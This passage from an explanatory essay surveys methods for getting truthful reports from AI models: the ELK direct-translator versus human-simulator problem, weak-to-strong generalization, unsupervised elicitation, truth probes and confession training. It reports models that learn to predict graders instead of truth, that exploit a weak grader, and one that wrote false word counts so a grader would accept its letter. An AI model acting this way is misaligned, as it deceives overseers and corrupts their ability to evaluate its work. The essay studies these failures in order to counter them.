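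| What happens | Camera shows | Person's answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only quiet nights and open thefts, both reporters match every label and get the same training score. Adding faked pictures that people label "Yes" makes things worse, because the human simulator then matches more labels than the direct translator does.

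A grader who reads a chatbot's answer is in the same position as the person watching the video. A model that has learned to predict what the grader will accept might internally represent the invented court case as doubtful and still score better by citing it.

How strongly training favours prediction of the grader depends on whether the grader's errors follow a pattern. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the penalty for each label is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave it. If the errors are random, the best a model can do is give the true answer a probability of 90%, for an average penalty of

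−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

If the grader's errors follow no pattern, learning the truth is also the best way to predict the labels. But if the grader always errs on the same kind of question, a model that learns this can reduce its penalty to zero, so training rewards it for reproducing the errors.

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training on easy cases would produce a direct translator, since the AI already has the information it needs, and they don't claim that a human simulator is more likely. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a proposal as soon as they find one plausible situation in which it fails.

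The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* apply this standard to a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for example with changes in the AI's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state only as a source of random numbers. It picks a situation that a person would consider possible after watching the video, and answers as if that situation were real. Its answers vary as the reward requires, but they are no more truthful than the human simulator's.

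### Strong models with weak teachers

To study the problem in practice, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the fallible human with a small model. The researchers, who were at OpenAI, fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. They measured how much of the gap between teacher and student the weak labels could close:

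gap recovered = (student with weak labels − teacher) ÷ (student with correct labels − teacher)

In a small image-classification experiment, the teacher was right 56.6% of the time, the student trained on its labels 64.2%, and the student trained on correct labels 74.9%. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also have scored 56.6%. Training on the teacher's labels therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between the teacher and the student trained on correct labels, or about 42%.

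The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. In almost every setting the student did better than its teacher, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | From near zero with the weakest teachers to over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
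| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never more than 20% |

The weakest result, on predicting preferences, is the most relevant to RLHF because reward models perform the same task. If a teacher predicted 60% of preferences correctly and a student could reach 75% with correct labels, recovering 10% of the gap would bring the student to 61.5%. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly for models that surpass their graders. They didn't train a language model against any of these reward models, so the results don't show how much over-optimisation would reduce even this small gain.

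A student can outperform its teacher because pretraining has already taught it much of what the task requires, and the labels only need to indicate which task it is. Burns and colleagues therefore tried adding a term to the training loss that reinforces the student's own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or did harm, when teacher and student were close in size. For reward models, the researchers gained 10 to 20 points by first training the student to predict the text of the answers, without showing it which ones people had preferred.

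Training for too long reduced the benefit. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy at predicting preferences often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the data. On language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 more points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that long training makes the student fit the teacher's mistakes.

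### Random and systematic errors

These students may have done well because small models make errors that are hard for large models to copy. To test this, Burns and colleagues built simple classifiers for science questions and gave the teacher only some of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce the teacher's labels. The student was hardly more accurate than the teacher. When the researchers instead used correct labels and flipped as many at random as the teacher had got wrong, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

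The researchers also added random errors to the teacher's labels, which already contained the teacher's mistakes. The student's accuracy came close to the teacher's, so training had removed most of the effect of the random errors but kept the teacher's mistakes.

Another test made copying as easy as possible by adding the teacher's opinion to each question, as a remark that the answer was correct or incorrect. Ordinary fine-tuning then recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on these tasks without the remarks. With the added confidence term, the figure fell from about 80% to about 5%, with a wide margin of error. Sycophancy tests present models with a user's opinion in much the same way.

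Human graders may be easier to copy than these teachers were, because language models learn from human text and so get a lot of practice at predicting what people will think. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their teachers' errors, but they warn that this may not hold when the teachers are people. Their results may also be too optimistic because the pretraining text probably contained questions similar to the test questions, along with answers. Knowledge that nobody has written down may be harder to bring out. The image experiment avoided this problem because the student's pretraining included no labels. The student still recovered a substantial part of the gap.

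According to the summary of theoretical work in *Trust Functions* (2026), student models inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data makes it possible to correct them, and students with weak teachers still do worse than models trained on correct labels.

Developers can avoid some of the bad labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained a classifier to predict which questions the strong model could answer. They used the strong model's own answers as labels for those questions and the weak teacher's labels for the rest. This method consistently did better than competing methods on three benchmarks.

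Another option is to train only on questions whose labels are reliable, as in the vault example, and hope what the model learns carries over to harder ones. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to chess puzzles that people find easy. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as before training or slightly worse. On language questions, large models trained on easy examples often did well on the full test. Correct labels for easy cases can help, but a developer can't assume they will help on cases too hard to label.

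### Training without outside labels

If the grader's labels are unreliable, a developer can also do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a set of claims as true or false by searching for labels that fit together. They scored each set of labels by

score = α × Σ ln P(label *i* given claim *i* and all the other labels) − contradictions

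The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all follow a single concept. Contradictions include cases where two different answers to the same problem are both labelled true. Without the count of contradictions, the search could raise the score by giving every claim the same label. The weight α balances the two parts. The search starts from a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or changes labels one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

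The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on other labels. The table gives the models' accuracy.

| Task | Correct or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% (correct) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA questions | 92.0% (correct) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
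| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (correct) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

People were right about the blog posts' authors only 60% of the time, so on that task the method brought out an ability that human labels could not have taught well.

Of these tasks, TruthfulQA comes closest to testing whether a model chooses truth or human belief. Labels that marked popular misconceptions as true might also have been consistent with each other, but the search mostly found the correct labels. However, TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether Llama's pretraining text included its answers. For helpfulness, the model's labels led to better predictions of the majority verdict of four people than one person's labels did. Because the study treated that verdict as correct,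 this result can't show whether the model avoided errors that most people share.

The researchers also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels. It scored higher on conversation and safety and lower on mathematics and programming. Another reward model did the scoring, so the comparison measures approval rather than whether the answers were true.

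The method can find only a concept that is already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model favored sorting poems that way. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this limit. Methods that make a model's answers fit together succeed when the pretrained model already approximates the source of the data well.

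The concept that stands out most in the data may also be something other than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such cases in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They asked Llama 3.1 models to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but most of the methods they tried sorted the statements by political leaning instead. On mathematics problems, accuracy fell when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, or when one solution had extra punctuation.

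They also tested two other conditions that are likely in practice. In one, almost all the training examples had the same correct label, as when a developer looks for rare malicious commands among safe ones. In the other, the data mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no factual answer, so a good method should have scored the opinions halfway between true and false. No method was reliably good under any of the three conditions. Combining several predictors, or adding training on easy labelled examples, helped only partly.

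### Reading truth from internal states

Instead of relying on a model's answers, researchers can use a probe to look for the truth in its internal activity. A linear probe labels a statement true or false from a weighted sum of the numbers in one of the model's layers. With enough correct labels, fitting one is easy. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, tries to do it without labels. The researchers give the model each statement twice, once marked true and once marked false, and fit a probe that assigns the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋. The penalty is

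(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when at least one of them is zero. A probe that tracks truth perfectly has no penalty, and neither does one that tracks whether a character in the prompt agrees with the statement, because a character who agrees with a statement disagrees with its denial. Farquhar and others showed in 2023 that the method can fail in this way, as Canavan and colleagues recount.

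The penalty also stays at zero if "true" and "false" swap places, so Canavan and colleagues reported whichever direction gave the better result, as did Wen and colleagues. They could identify that direction only because they had correct labels.

Fitting a probe with correct labels removes that ambiguity and shows how well a probe can detect the truth. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, such a probe was right 72% of the time on average, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning the model first on a weak teacher's partly wrong labels made the truth easier to detect, and a probe then fitted with correct labels reached 78%. Bottman and Oblomkov similarly found that a probe could still separate true verdicts from false ones after training had taught their model to bluff.

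But a probe can't detect a mistake that the model doesn't represent as a mistake, which may be why one failed on the persuasive wrong answers that Wen and colleagues studied in 2024. A probe can also fail on new kinds of statements if it has learned a feature that happened to correlate with truth in the labelled examples. Canavan and colleagues tested a probe fitted to simple statements about which number was larger, and it also did worse on their harder tests.

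### Rewarding confessions

A developer can also try to reward honesty separately from the quality of the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a second output, the confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only on honesty. Admitting a fault raises the reward for the confession and leaves the reward for the main answer unchanged, so the model has less reason to hide what it did.

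In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. A grader who trusted those numbers would have approved the letter. The model wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all responses, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The share of violations it failed to confess would therefore be higher, at about 9% if it broke instructions in half of its responses, or 22% if it did so in a fifth.

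In another experiment, OpenAI computed the rewards for both the main answers and the confessions with a weaker model that was easy to fool. The model being trained learned to exploit this grader in its main answers, which seemed to improve but got worse according to a stronger evaluator. Meanwhile, its confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak model graded them. By the end, it confessed in nearly every case where it had broken instructions.

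OpenAI argues that an honest account is usually easier to produce than a false one detailed enough to convince the judge. This assumption may not hold for a model that is good at inventing such accounts. The method also requires the developer to keep the two rewards separate. If confessing lowered the reward for the main answer, the model would again have a reason to conceal what it did.

Confessions are less useful against plausible errors that the model represents as true. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not recognised. If a model cites an invented court case that it represents as doubtful, a confession could reveal the doubt, but if it represents the case as real, even an honest confession will repeat the error. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept that used relatively little computation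 and data, and the results come from its own tests.

### Checking against known answers

Training on a weaker supervisor's labels, searching for labels that are consistent with one another, probing a model's activations and eliciting confessions can at best recover what the model represents as true. These methods can reduce lies, flattery and some guesses, but they can't supply a person's birthday that was missing from the training text or correct a falsehood that the model learned as fact.

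Methods for training models without reliable labels need known answers to show that they have worked. Burns and colleagues repeatedly compared their student models with correct labels while developing their methods, so they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for a fairer final test. Wen and colleagues trained models without outside labels but still expect people to check that the model has understood a concept as intended.

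Easy questions can't show whether a model reports the truth or predicts the grader, because both kinds of model give the same answers to them. A developer needs questions that the grader gets wrong and someone else gets right. One way to create them is to give graders little time or hide some of the documents from them. The developer then trains a model on the graders' verdicts and compares its answers with those of experts who had the time and documents the graders lacked. If the model agrees with the experts where the graders were wrong, it isn't just predicting those graders.

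The model might still be predicting what the experts believe. A model that had learned to give whatever answer a careful expert would believe could also pass this test, and would differ from a truthful model only where the experts are mistaken. Questions that later events settle, such as whether a drug passed its trial, can reveal that difference because their answers don't depend on what any expert believed beforehand. But a developer has to wait for those answers, and they must not already be in the model's training data.
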